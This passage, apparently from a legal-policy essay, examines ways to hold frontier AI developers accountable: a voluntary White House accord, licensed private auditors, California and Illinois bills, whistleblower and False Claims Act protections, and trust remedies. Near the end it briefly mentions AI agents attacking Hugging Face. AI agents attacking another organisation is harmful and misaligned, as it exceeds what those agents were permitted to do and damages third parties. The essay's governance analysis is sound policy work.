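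The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September, extends outside review to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

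According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. By then they also "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Nobody can sue a company just for missing these dates. But the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people come to regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by a careless developer might therefore one day cite the accord in court.

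### State-approved inspectors

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

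If a thief used Pellworth's certified system to steal $10 million from a bank, the bank could not ordinarily recover the money from Pellworth. But Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, so a company in Hugging Face's position could still sue. He also suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as damage below $500 million.

Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent auditor's licence, and every developer that auditor had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. He admits that this remedy is crude. If one auditor had certified most of the large developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all because of one company's misconduct.

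California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would similarly have had the attorney general approve private certifiers and given certified developers a defence against suits over injury and property damage. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

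An auditor can only check a company against a standard. If the standard covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, Pellworth could pass every audit even if its system favored the chief executive and its board sold the company to the conglomerate. These measures create duties to be inspected, or in AB 1405's case duties for the inspectors, but no duty to run the system for the public. Ball's plan and the original SB 813 would also take away a legal claim that some victims might otherwise have.

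### Employees

The engineer who added the chief executive's instruction knows more about it than any auditor, but she could lose her job and her shares by reporting it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects some whistleblowers at AI developers, mainly staff who handle the most serious safety risks and who report a breach of the act or a danger of catastrophe to the authorities or their superiors. A catastrophe means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, which slanted answers about the chief executive would be very unlikely to cause.

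California also has a more general protection for employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Slanting answers may not break any law. But if a statute made Pellworth a trustee, the instruction would violate that statute, and the engineer would have a legal violation to report.

She might have another option if a federal agency uses the system. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Suppose Pellworth won a contract by promising that its system was neutral, and the court put the government's loss at $40 million. The company would owe three times that, $120 million, and the engineer could receive up to $36 million. She would have to prove that Pellworth knew its promise was false and that neutrality mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Act would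 not help anyone who reported a public danger that had cost the government no money.

### What a court could order

A court can make a trustee give an account of what she received, what she did with it and why. If she kept poor records, the court may resolve doubts against her. An account of Pellworth's system could list every standing instruction, every copy of the weights and everyone with access to them, so the public's representative could learn of the chief executive's instruction without first having to guess that it existed. If somebody had stolen a copy, the records might show who took it, but not where it went next.

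Irreversible harm is a good reason for an injunction, because money cannot repair it, but it is hard to get the order in time. In 1999 someone published a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. An industry group won an order in January 2000 against people who had posted the code, but the code had already spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned the order because so many people had the code that it was probably no longer a secret. The weights of an AI system could spread that widely within hours. A trust should therefore require notice long enough before a release for someone to go to court.

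A court can also remove a trustee. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the Privy Council, Britain's court of appeal for its colonies, held that the main consideration is the beneficiaries' welfare, so they do not always have to prove misconduct. Removal would work well against the chief executive, because his successor could delete the instruction. It would work less well against a whole company, because the new trustee would need computers and engineers, and the engineers might leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Removal also would not retrieve a copy of the system that the old trustee had hidden.

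Finally, a court can make a trustee surrender any profit from a breach. If Pellworth's founder secretly sold a copy of the weights for $50 million, he would have to hand over the money. That would at least discourage the next sale, but the buyer might still have the copy. The remedy also does little when the wrongdoer made no money. The founder would earn nothing by publishing the weights for free, and it is hard to see what profit OpenAI made from its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

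The table compares what each enforcer can generally get from an American developer under existing law.

| Enforcer | An account | An injunction | Removal of those in charge | Surrender of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes from a charity; otherwise whatever a subpoena produces | Yes | Usually only at a charity | Yes, where state law allows it |
| Member of the public | Only with a special interest in a charity | Only with standing | Only with a special interest in a charity | Seldom |
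| Shareholder of a PBC | Board minutes and papers | Yes, with enough shares | By voting, with enough votes | Yes, but the money goes to the company |
| Regulator | Whatever its statute lets it inspect | Usually, through a court | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | No | No | No |
| Employee | No, but she can report what she has seen | Seldom | No | No, but she may share in what the government recovers for false claims |
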